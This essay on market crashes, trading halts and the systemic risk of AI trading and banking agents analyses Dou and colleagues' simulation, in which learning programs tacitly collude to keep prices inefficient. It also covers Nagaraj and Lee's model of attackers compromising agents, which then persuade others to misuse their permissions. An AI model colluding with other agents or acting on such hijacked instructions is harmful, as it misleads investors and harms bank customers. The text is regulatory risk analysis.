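A trading halt triggered by an index can miss a crash among similar funds. In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares with statistical models, suddenly lost a lot of money. They usually bought shares their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, so they expected to be safe from market-wide moves.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who investigated the losses that year, could not see what the funds owned. They instead simulated a very simple strategy of the same kind, which buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, it would have had the following results:

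| Day in August 2007 | Return | Left of an initial 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | -4.6% | 95 |
| Wednesday 8 | -11.3% | 85 |
| Thursday 9 | -11.4% | 75 |
| Friday 10 | +23.7% | 93 |

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund, perhaps one that needed cash because of mortgage losses, sold a portfolio of this type in a hurry. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar positions, forcing some to sell too. The rebound on Friday supports this explanation, since bad news about hundreds of companies is unlikely to have reversed in a day. A fund that had cut its positions on Thursday would have missed most of the recovery. The explanation is still an inference from simulated returns, and the first seller has never come forward.

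Competition had also made the funds more fragile. Before trading costs, the simple strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, so a fund had to borrow much more to earn the same return. LTCM had increased its leverage for much the same reason, by shrinking its capital while keeping its positions.

Exchanges introduced no new controls afterward. The funds were selling some shares and buying others, so the index hardly moved on the first two days, too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

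### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The main official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The crash began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades only electronically. Investors were already nervous about European government debt that afternoon, and there were fewer buy orders than usual.

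| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's algorithm starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3%, and arbitrage trades pull shares down with it |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses the E-mini |
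| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:47:54 | A share in the consulting firm Accenture trades at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it started |

High-frequency traders use very fast computers to buy and sell many times a day and rarely hold a position for long. In those 14 seconds, they mostly passed the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders made up about half of all trading.

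This mattered because the seller's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts trade in one minute, such an algorithm sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 100,000 in a minute, it sells 9,000 in the following minute, although no new buyer has appeared. The seller's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause.

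The pause lasted only five seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, had a safeguard against cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. It stopped all trades if a cascade would have moved the price by more than six index points, about half a percent. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the price at which trading restarted.

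Shares had no such common safeguard. According to CME Group's own account, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some companies, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, where prices kept falling. Some sell orders reached stub quotes, absurd prices such as one cent that market makers posted only because they had to offer a price at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 300 shares and funds changed hands at least 60% away from their earlier prices, in over 20,000 trades. The exchanges cancelled these trades.

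### The dispute over the cause

The official report blamed the large sell order. According to Fortune (2016), many people criticised this conclusion, including the CME. One objection is that the order was small relative to trading volume. Duffy (2010), the CME's chairman, told the Senate that about 1.6 million E-minis had traded between 2 and 3 p.m., so even the full 75,000 contracts would be less than 5% of that volume.

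But volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb when traders pass the same contracts around. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to measure how many contracts short-term intermediaries, including high-frequency traders, were willing to hold. Their combined position never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days. The algorithm sold almost six times that many before the pause, while other investors were also selling, so the official view looks stronger on this measure.

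The same records show that high-frequency traders responded to prices in the same way as on the three days before, which gives little support to the popular idea that they suddenly changed their behaviour. Even so, an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, concluded that they had made the fall worse by taking the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could reach them (Kirilenko and colleagues). The data show clearly who traded, but not how far prices would have fallen without the high-frequency traders.

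Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasise arbitrage. Normally, if the E-mini falls too far, arbitrageurs buy it and sell the same shares elsewhere, which connects a big seller to buyers in other markets. When these trades stop, the seller has only local buyers. The shares whose prices diverged first between exchanges were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and it is hard to tell how much the breakdown in arbitrage caused the crash or resulted from it.

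Five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders he intended to cancel. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Hedgeweek reports that one of his programs accounted for 20% to 29% of all sell orders. Those orders may have pushed prices down and scared off buyers, but he cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

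These explanations are mostly compatible. A large seller found few buyers, spoofing may have driven some away, and arbitrage then failed to bring in others. None of the algorithms involved, except Sarao's, seems to have been illegal or broken.

### Price bands for single shares

In 2010 regulators banned stub quotes and introduced temporary trading halts for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly. From 2013 they replaced the halts with price bands, known as limit up-limit down. All American exchanges must apply these at the same time, so traders can no longer avoid a halt by sending an order to another exchange.

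For most large companies, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the last five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 cannot trade below $95 or above $105. The band is wider for smaller companies. If buyers and sellers do not return to prices inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

The band moves with the average, so a price can still fall a long way if it falls slowly. But it can't drop to one cent in a few minutes, which is the kind of error the rule was designed to prevent.

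### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software update. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight computers that sent the firm's orders to exchanges. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the update reused the signal that switched it on.

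The old function was meant to break a customer's order into small pieces and send them until the order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the step that kept count to an earlier point in the program, so the function kept sending pieces after the order was complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 shares. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.2 billion in shares it had sold short. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven computers that were working properly, so those began sending wrong orders too.

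Other firms put $400 million into Knight within days, and a rival bought it the next year. Knight's failure differed from the earlier episodes because one firm's program caused it. Losses did not spread far because the firms on the other side of Knight's trades got paid.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

The US market access rule, meant to prevent this kind of accident, had already been in force since 2011. It requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, including orders from clients who trade directly under the broker's name. Before the rule, some brokers let clients trade without any checks.

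The broker must reject an order that would take a client, or the broker itself, above a preset limit on total exposure. If the limit is 100 and existing orders and positions come to 95, an order for 10 is rejected. The broker must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, and repeated orders that look like a mistake. It must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

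Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The system also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. In 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Automatic pre-trade checks probably would have prevented most of the loss, so the case is better evidence that the rule is well designed than that brokers follow it.

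The checks do much less to prevent failures caused by several firms' trades combined. Each broker sees only the orders that go through it, as each bank saw only its own dealings with Archegos. The quantitative funds of 2007 could each have been within its limits. The mutual fund company in 2010 was selling contracts it could afford to sell, to protect shares it already owned.

### When halts help and when they don't

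The CME's five-second pause is well regarded because prices began to recover immediately afterwards. That is only one case, and prices may have been about to recover anyway. But it makes sense that a pause would help, because willing buyers needed a moment to notice how cheap the contracts were. Kirilenko and colleagues favour such short pauses over taxes or limits on fast trading.

Price bands worked much less well on August 24, 2015. American markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a single one.

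Arbitrage normally keeps the price of such a fund close to the value of the shares it owns. If the fund trades at 90 and its shares are worth 100, a trader can buy the fund and sell the shares. But when some of the shares are halted or have not opened yet, the trader can't sell them or even know what they are worth. Many traders stayed away that morning, and some funds fell by 30% or more while the shares they owned fell far less. The fall in the funds' prices then set off more halts. Each halt may have protected investors in one share, but together the halts weakened the arbitrage that kept fund prices in line. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a halt, partly to prevent such repeated halts.

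A halt can also bring selling forward. An investor who expects trading to halt when the market has fallen 7% may rush to sell at 5% or 6%, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and co-authors, presents a model in which prices become more volatile as they approach the limit.

What happened in China in January 2016 fits the model well. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 4, prices reached the second limit a few minutes after the first halt ended. On January 7, they reached it about two minutes after the halt, and the market had been open for less than half an hour altogether. The authorities dropped the rule that night. The two limits were so close together that investors had a strong reason to sell quickly.

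American limits are further apart. Falling prices triggered the market-wide halt four times in March 2020 but never reached the second limit on those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, but its members run the system they were judging, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. On March 16 shares kept falling after trading resumed. The panic ended only when central banks stepped in, so halts seem more useful when buyers need time than when they need money.

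### Traders that learn to hold back

A learning program finds its own strategy, whereas people wrote the rules for the programs described so far, even if they did not foresee the results. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) says that trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other big markets. That figure may be too high, because other researchers give a similar one for all algorithmic trading.

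Q-learning is one of the simplest learning methods. The program keeps a score for each action it could take in each situation. It usually takes the action with the best score but sometimes tries another at random. After each action, it adjusts that action's score towards the result it got.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which several such programs traded against one another. Each had information about an asset's value that the wider market lacked. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to earn more than traders should when they compete.

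A simplified example shows where the extra profit comes from. Two traders know a share is worth 10 more than its price. Each share either of them buys raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price.

| Units bought by each trader | Rise in the price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| 3.33 (competition) | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 2.5 (holding back) | 5 | 12.5 |

If one trader buys 2.5, the other can earn about 14 by buying 3.75, so two sensible traders who meet only once will not limit themselves to 2.5. They might if they meet repeatedly, because each can later punish the other for buying more.

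Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs came to collude. In one, the programs learned price-trigger strategies under some conditions. They traded cautiously as long as the price moved as expected and aggressively after it moved too much, which made cheating unprofitable. This requires a market with little random trading, because otherwise cheating can't be distinguished from noise, and many investors who do not react to information about the asset's value.

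Under other conditions, a learning error happened to benefit all the programs. A program that traded aggressively sometimes lost money by bad luck. It then gave aggressive trading a low score and stopped doing it, so it never learned that aggressive trading was profitable on average.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for behaviour without agreement or intent. His objection is reasonable for the second mechanism, which is a shared learning error and would be hard to prosecute. But the effect on other investors is much the same as that of deliberate collusion, since prices contain less information and trading costs them more. The Wharton result is limited to simple programs that learned in a fairly stable simulated market, whereas real firms and their rivals often change their programs.

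### A run among AI investors

The learning error is more dangerous when it makes every investor leave at once. *Ex Machina*, a paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank, uses AI agents as the investors in a standard model of a run on a fund. The fund has 50 investors, and the 30 who can act must each choose between withdrawing 1 now and staying for an uncertain payment later.

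If W of the other investors redeem, staying pays:

2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W)

θ (theta) is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1. The 1.25 is there because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the loss falls on those who stay. Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 1.2. If 20 others redeem, it pays exactly 1, and if all 29 others do, it pays 0.79.

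If θ is below 0.5, every investor should redeem regardless of what the others do, and if it is above about 0.77, every investor should stay. In between, each investor should do what it expects the others to do, so a run is possible in theory, but so is no run.

One group of agents used Q-learning and was trained in 25 separate rounds of 500,000 episodes each. The other used DeepSeek's R1-0528, an openly available language model that writes out its reasoning. Each of the 30 language-model investors was a separate copy that read a description of the fund and made one decision. Anand and colleagues repeated this three times.

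They also tested two complications. In one, θ was the probability that the fund paid out at all, so staying sometimes paid nothing, but the average payoff was the same. In the other, each investor saw only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

| Setting | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| All see θ, no default | All redeem below 0.56, all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay between 0.5 and 0.77 |
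| All see θ, fund may default | Excessive redemptions up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Private estimates of θ, no default | More redeem than theory predicts when estimates are poor | Close to the theory |

The second row is the most worrying for Q-learning. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6. Each result moves this score a tenth of the way towards the payoff received, so a default, which pays nothing, lowers it to 1.44. After five defaults in a row, the score is below 0.95 and redeeming looks better. The chance of this is only about 1 in 3,000, but with enough attempts it will happen. The program then redeems and rarely tests whether staying has become worthwhile again. As other programs also start redeeming, staying does become less profitable.

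Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove and later avoids cold ones too. The effect depends on how the programs are designed. At a θ of 0.8, programs that learned more slowly kept choosing to stay for much longer, though Anand and colleagues think this only delays the problem. Smaller losses in a default also helped. Experimenting at a constant rate would make the programs' scores reflect the true average better, but firms have to pay for experiments with real money.

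The language models had no such history. They calculated the average payment correctly and ignored the risk around it, but they differed in how they expected one another to act. At a θ of 0.55, some expected the rest to stay because that was best for everyone, while others expected a run, assumed that each investor was equally likely to redeem or stay, or prepared for the worst. They differed even though they had identical instructions and Anand and colleagues had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

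Partial redemptions can be better than a full run. When θ is 0.6, those who stay get about 1.13 if 10 others redeem and 0.96 if 22 do. Small changes can lead to either result, which makes a supervisor's job difficult.

In the experiment, copies of one model did not always act together, contrary to the fear that they would. Thirty copies disagreed when the description gave them no reason to prefer one expectation over another. When each received its own estimate of θ, all 30 reasoned the same way and chose differently only because their estimates differed.

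The language models may have performed well partly because they recognised a famous problem. In the setting with private estimates, some of their written reasoning identified the situation as a "global game", the textbook model for it. Anand and colleagues tested a version of the instructions that never mentioned a fund, but only in the setting without private estimates. The models redeemed less often with that version, so their decisions depend partly on wording. Written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer.

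Anand and colleagues tested one language model, which made a single decision with no chance to learn or see what others did. They did not mix the two types of investor or give either type real money. The results are useful for finding mechanisms, but they don't measure how likely a run by AI investors is.

### Do language models follow the herd?

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested herding more directly in 2025. They gave language models a trading task that had previously been used with people, in which each trader has some private information about an asset and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and so copied others less. But when told to maximise profit, they followed the herd when that was the profitable choice.

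The experiment is mildly reassuring about panic, but less so about firms that give their agents only a profit target. Each agent in the experiment had information independent of the others'. Real agents may read the same news through the same model, and they could then make the same mistake without copying anyone. Theories of shared models, such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026), focus on this danger.

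Agents could also influence each other through what they write. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates depositors who can withdraw or stay, and who can post messages for others to read. A language model makes each decision, and the network of contacts imitates activity on Twitter in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The study covers 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points. Because the model stands in for human depositors, and the study checks its choices against laboratory experiments with people, the results are a better guide to how messages spread a run than to how AI agents would behave with their owners' money.

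AI agents that manage bank accounts could speed up a bank run even if they judged the bank correctly. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve raised this risk in November 2026, according to CNA. Trading halts and price bands would not slow the run, because they apply only to trades on an exchange.

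## Applying capital, limits and stress tests to AI agents

AI agents are software systems that use an AI model to pursue a goal with limited human direction. A bank might use a thousand of them to answer customers, make payments and look for fraud. It would probably build many of them on one model, and its rivals might choose the same one. Bank regulators already deal with a similar problem, because banks that own the same assets tend to get into trouble together. Whether capital requirements, limits and stress tests would help with AI agents depends largely on how often the agents fail at the same time.

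### The arithmetic of shared faults

Suppose each of N agents has an uncertain daily loss with a standard deviation of σ, and the losses of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average loss is then:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second part shrinks as the number of agents grows, because one agent's good day offsets another's bad one. The first part stays the same however many agents there are. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss (the square root of its variance) as a percentage of one agent's:

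| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |

With a correlation ρ of only 0.1, a thousand agents spread their risk about as well as ten independent ones, and adding another 9,000 hardly helps. The Basel II formula depends on ρ in much the same way.

A correlation of 0.1 can also be very hard to notice. Suppose each agent makes a costly error on 1% of days, and a tenth of those errors come from a fault in the shared model that affects every agent at once. The correlation between the agents' errors is then about 0.1. On 999 days out of 1,000, about nine of the thousand agents make an error, and on the remaining day they all do. A year has roughly a 70% chance of passing without such a day, and the agents would then look independent in that year's records.

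### The expected harm from one agent

Nagaraj and Lee develop a detailed theory of this problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). The paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, where they work. Lee also co-wrote the study of herding among language models.

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default by the amount at risk and the share of that amount they would lose in a default. One proposal adapts this formula to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, which is the number of accounts, records or dollars the action can affect.

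The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before a person checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity depends on how much of the damage people can detect in time and undo. The following values come from the paper's main example, in which an agent serves a bank's customers:

| | Normal session | Session under attack |
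|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one in 12 steps | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the damage that nobody can undo | 15% | 75% |
| Reach, compared with normal | 1 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the last three rows gives an expected harm about 240 times higher in a session under attack. The same attack makes the agent misbehave, hides the damage and gives the agent access to more systems, so estimating the three factors separately and multiplying their averages understates the expected loss. In the full simulation, which also includes rare large losses, that method gives $838 per session instead of the true $1,775. Sessions under attack are 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%.

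Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers and the other figures in their paper to be plausible and did not estimate them from any real system. The paper can therefore show how a mechanism works but not how large the danger is.

### Many agents on one model

In the same simulation, covering losses in 99% of outcomes takes $2,245 for a single agent. For 256 agents with unrelated faults, it takes $153 per agent, much closer to the average loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a model, it takes $782 per agent.

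A simpler version shows where this floor comes from. Suppose a fault in the shared model occurs in 3% of periods and causes a loss of 100 per agent, while the agents' own separate errors add an average loss of 15 per agent. The expected loss is 18 per agent. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Unlike value-at-risk, it takes into account how bad those cases are. In the worst 5% of periods, the shared fault occurs three times out of five, so the average loss is 60 plus 15, or 75. They get almost the same result when they simulate 2,048 agents. Without the shared fault, the figure would fall towards 15 as the number of agents grew.

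This calculation assumes the fault affects every agent equally. Real agents have different instructions and see different information, and in the fund-run experiment, thirty copies of one language model often disagreed. If the fault hit only half the agents, the floor would be 45. A shared model is therefore a reason to suspect a high correlation, but the correlation still has to be measured.

### Faults that pass between agents

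Agents can also harm each other. An attacker who takes over one agent may reach others through shared passwords or tools. If each agent has such links to eight others, and the attack succeeds along each link 10% of the time, a compromised agent passes the problem on to 0.8 others on average. The outbreak then dies out. Above an average of 1, it can take over a large part of the group:

| Others that each compromised agent affects, on average | Share of agents in a large outbreak |
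|---|---|
| 0.8 | Close to none |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

If agents can write to each other, a compromised agent can also spread trouble by persuading others to do something harmful with their own legitimate permissions. Suppose each compromised agent can write to eight others and has a 5% chance of persuading each one. It then affects another 0.4 agents on average, bringing the total to 1.2, so an outbreak could reach almost a third of the agents even though the technical links are as safe as before.

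The two numbers can be added only if a persuaded agent can spread the attack in both ways. Nagaraj and Lee admit that if the agent can pass on only the persuasion, the larger number determines whether the outbreak spreads. In this example the larger number is 0.8, so the outbreak dies out. They also assume that the links are random, but real agents may depend on a few busy hubs, which would change the threshold.

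Separating the agents into groups limits the damage, as it did for the ten banks in the network example. At an average of 2.0, an outbreak that starts in one of four isolated groups reaches at most 20% of all agents. But this works only if the agents can't write across groups either, and Nagaraj and Lee say nobody currently separates agents this way. Separation also fails if an attacker gets into all four groups at once.

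According to the paper, agents built on entirely different models can still share a risk. Suppose each agent's own errors cause an average loss of 15, and each agent also incurs a fraction of the other agents' average loss because it partly copies what they do. If that fraction is 10% in calm periods, the average loss settles at 16.7. If it rises to 60% under stress, every agent's expected loss more than doubles at the same time, to 37.5.

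Nobody has shown that agents copy each other more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. In the herding experiment, language models copied less than people did. But when the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of the models' decisions became plain errors, even though the stated probabilities were the same. Repeating the experiment with less time or worse information would test the conjecture directly.

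### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot control irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recall or a leak of private data. In their example, a bank wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. In their most dangerous scenario, 0.59% of all sessions include an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. More than half of the worst 1% would therefore include such a loss, which puts the average for that group at $29,700 or more. The average in their simulation is about $148,000, because most of these losses are well above $50,000.

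Hiring more reviewers or getting better at reversing mistakes doesn't lower this figure, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that neither can prevent or undo an irreversible action. They acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption. If reviewers could stop some of these actions, the loss would fall in proportion. Review could then bring the loss from $148,000 to below $2,500, but only by stopping more than 98% of them.

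This standard is harder to meet when there are many sessions. In another version of the model, reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they look at, and an irreversible loss occurs in about 0.066% of sessions. A bank with a million sessions a year would have about 660 such losses.

A later part of the paper makes a similar claim about monitoring many agents while they work. It assumes that no monitoring policy can affect how often irreversible actions occur, so the chance of an eventual disaster is the same under every policy. The market access rule is a counterexample, because its automatic checks can stop a bad order before anyone trades on it. Nagaraj and Lee would probably count such a check as prevention, since they use that term for sending irreversible payments through a separate authorisation. In practice, then, a check has to come before the action, because an alarm raised afterwards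 is useful only when people can still reverse what the agent did.

### Paying for the losses

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no safeguard can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. Capital works because bank losses are in money, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, and more money can make up for the loss later. An agent might leak records, break a rule and send money to the wrong person in the same session, and there is no agreed rate for converting one kind of harm into another. The controls aren't interchangeable either, since extra reviewers can't replace a system that reverses payments, and some harms, such as leaked data, can't be undone with any reserve.

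This argument is convincing for leaked data but weaker for money. The irreversible harm in its main example is a lost transfer, typically of about $80,000. A bank can absorb that loss with capital, as it does when a borrower never repays a loan. Basel rules already require capital for operational losses such as fraud and system failures. Capital could keep a bank solvent after its agents made expensive mistakes, but it would do little to prevent those mistakes or to help outsiders whom the bank did not compensate.

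Insurance would spread the cost over many firms, which works well for separate errors but badly for shared ones. In the simulation with 256 agents, an insurer would need to hold about five times as much money per agent if all the agents used one model. An insurer that overlooked this could end up like AIG. But an insurer would see which models its customers used, and could charge more for the most common one. That would give firms a reason to choose a different model, a reason they don't have if they consider only their own risk.

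A bond would make the money available in advance. The firm that runs the agents would deposit it with a third party, as traders post initial margin, and lose it if the agents did damage. This would protect victims even if the firm went bankrupt. The right amount is hard to choose. For example, if a firm with 1,000 agents posts $1 million, the bond easily covers separate errors that cost $10,000 on an ordinary day, but it covers only a fifth of the $5 million loss from a shared fault that costs $5,000 per agent. Credit Suisse made a similar mistake with Archegos by keeping the margin fixed while the position grew.

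Under liability law, victims receive compensation only after someone has proved who was at fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why that is difficult for agents. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not how banks will use it. Another company may adapt the model. The bank knows what it wants the model to do but may not know about faults that others built in. Some faults appear only when the parts work together. Legal responsibility usually depends on what someone could have foreseen, and an agent's choices are hard to foresee.

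The proposal would keep the firm that uses an agent mainly responsible but give its suppliers a share of the responsibility that reflects their knowledge and control. This seems sensible because only the supplier of a shared model can fix a fault for everyone who uses it. Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped pay for the research, though the proposal would put more responsibility on companies like it.

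Liability, like insurance, works poorly when everyone claims at once. If a fault costs 1,000 customers $10 each and the supplier has only $2,000, each customer recovers $2. Insurance, bonds and liability can all give firms a reason to be careful, but each needs someone with enough money to cover the largest losses.

### Limits on spending, permissions and shared models

Exposure limits are easier to apply to AI agents than capital requirements because they can stop a loss from growing. If each of 1,000 agents may pay out at most $10,000 a day, no single agent can ruin the firm. Together they can still lose $10 million a day, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. The banks that dealt with Archegos had separate limits, but no one added up its positions across all of them.

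A firm can also remove dangerous permissions from its agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula for many agents, removing a permission from half of the exposed agents helps as much as halving, for each agent, the extra chance that a shared fault triggers the dangerous action. With their numbers, either change cuts the average harm in the worst periods from 30% of the maximum to 16%. However, agents with fewer permissions are less useful. An agent that can't make payments can still prepare them for someone else to send, but then the firm has to pay that person.

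A limit on how much a firm relies on one model would most closely resemble the Basel cap on lending to one borrower. If losses from agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.1, a firm that split its 1,000 agents equally between four unrelated models, instead of running them all on one, would cut the standard deviation of their average loss from 32% of a single agent's to 16%.

For a system of banks, the best arrangement is less obvious. Suppose there are four banks and four models, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a year, independently of the others:

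| Arrangement | Chance of a fault in a year | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| All banks use one model | 1% | All the agents at all four banks |
| Each bank uses a different model | About 4% | All the agents at one bank |
| Each bank divides its agents between the four models | About 4% | A quarter of the agents at every bank |

The last arrangement is the best if a bank can cope without a quarter of its agents, because no bank has to stop. Otherwise it is the worst, because all four banks stop about 4% of the time instead of 1%. The two banks that swapped half their assets faced the same choice. A rule that each bank may use a given model for at most 25% of its agents would allow only the last arrangement. Before setting such a rule, regulators would have to find out how much of its work a bank can do without a quarter of its agents.

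The models also have to differ in what they are built on and where they run. PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*, which covers reports from October 2025, describes the Financial Stability Board's concern that a few suppliers provide the specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. Two AI products from different companies might run in the same data centre or be built on the same model, so a bank could comply with the limit and still depend on one supplier.

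A bank's staff may not be able to take over if its AI agents fail. In Meng and Chen's model, people who rely on AI lose some of the skill they need to work without it, so a market that has moved to similar AI systems can't easily move back. Keeping some staff in practice would be expensive in the same way as holding extra capital, because the bank wouldn't need them most of the time.

### Testing many agents together

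In a system-wide stress test of banks, testers have to ask firms what they would do or model their behaviour. With AI agents, testers can run the actual software. They could connect several hundred copies to a simulated market and payment system, apply a shock and record how many take the same harmful action. They could then change the mix of models, or stop the agents from writing to each other, and run the test again. They could use the results to estimate how correlated the agents' actions are and how easily faults spread.

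Tests of one agent at a time can miss this risk. Raising the correlation in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of the limits on single sessions, because the correlation changes how many agents have a bad session together, not how bad each session is. The choice of scenario also matters. Losses reached 1.5 to 2.3 times every limit when several conditions worsened moderately at once, whereas a severe change in one condition often broke only some of the limits.

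One proposed stress test combines two methods. The bottom-up method adds up the damage the agents could do in a crisis and subtracts what the controls could prevent or reverse. For example, an agent in calm conditions might be able to do damage of 0.3 while its controls can handle 1.5, which makes it safe. Under attack, the same agent could do damage of 2.2 while its controls handled only 0.6, leaving a shortfall of 1.6. The subtraction applies only to reversible harm.

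The top-down method predicts losses from a few indicators, such as how long agents work without being checked, how much they can access and how freely they can write to each other. If the two methods disagree, the indicators are probably missing something important. In one simulation, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk when they were complete, but only 53% when the simulation included a hidden source of risk.

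Comparing the methods is a good idea, but the top-down method needs records of past incidents. A firm may have had only one failure that affected all its agents, or none, which is too few for an estimate. For now, the bottom-up method and direct trials seem more useful.

One of the proposed indicators measures model monoculture, the use of the same or very similar models by many firms or agents. It is a Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares, which economists normally use to measure how concentrated an industry is. If one model runs all the agents, the index is 1. If four models run a quarter each, it is 0.25, and if one runs 70% and three others run 10% each, it is 0.52.

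The index is easy to calculate, and supervisors could start with it. But if the four equal models all derived from one original, the index would still be 0.25, when 1 might be more accurate. A better measure would be how often the models make the same mistakes when given the same difficult tasks. This would be harder to compile and would depend on the tasks, but it would be much closer to the ρ in the formula.

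A third approach is to look for similar behaviour in real markets. Meng and Chen studied 99.5 million holdings reported by American investment institutions from 2013 to 2024. They estimated that the signals of AI-using investors have a correlation of about 0.6 and that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They also found that AI users' returns were about as close together in stressed markets as in calm ones, while other investors' returns spread out by 41%. One would expect this if the AI users were making the same errors.

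However, the estimate of how many institutions used AI relies partly on how similar their holdings had become. Institutions can also hold the same shares because they follow the same index or like the same companies, so the 18% to 54% range is at best a rough guide. Most of the data also predate AI agents, and the period contains few crises.

Stress tests would need to differ between industries. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) stresses that the risks from interacting AI systems depend on the setting and on interactions that nobody can predict from the parts alone. One of the paper's two scenarios is an electricity grid in which trading agents could follow one another or learn to keep prices high. Both scenarios are imagined, so they can suggest what to test for but not how likely it is.

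### Can cheap testing replace the other tools?

Agents differ from banks in ways that might make most of these tools unnecessary. A developer can copy an agent a thousand times and test each copy in a simulated crisis like that of 2008, which nobody can do with a bank. The developer can then correct any fault it finds and send the correction to every user the same day. If something still goes wrong, the firm can switch the agents off, because there are no depositors to protect. On this view, the financial rules exist because banks are hard to test and repair, and firms should spend their money on testing agents instead.

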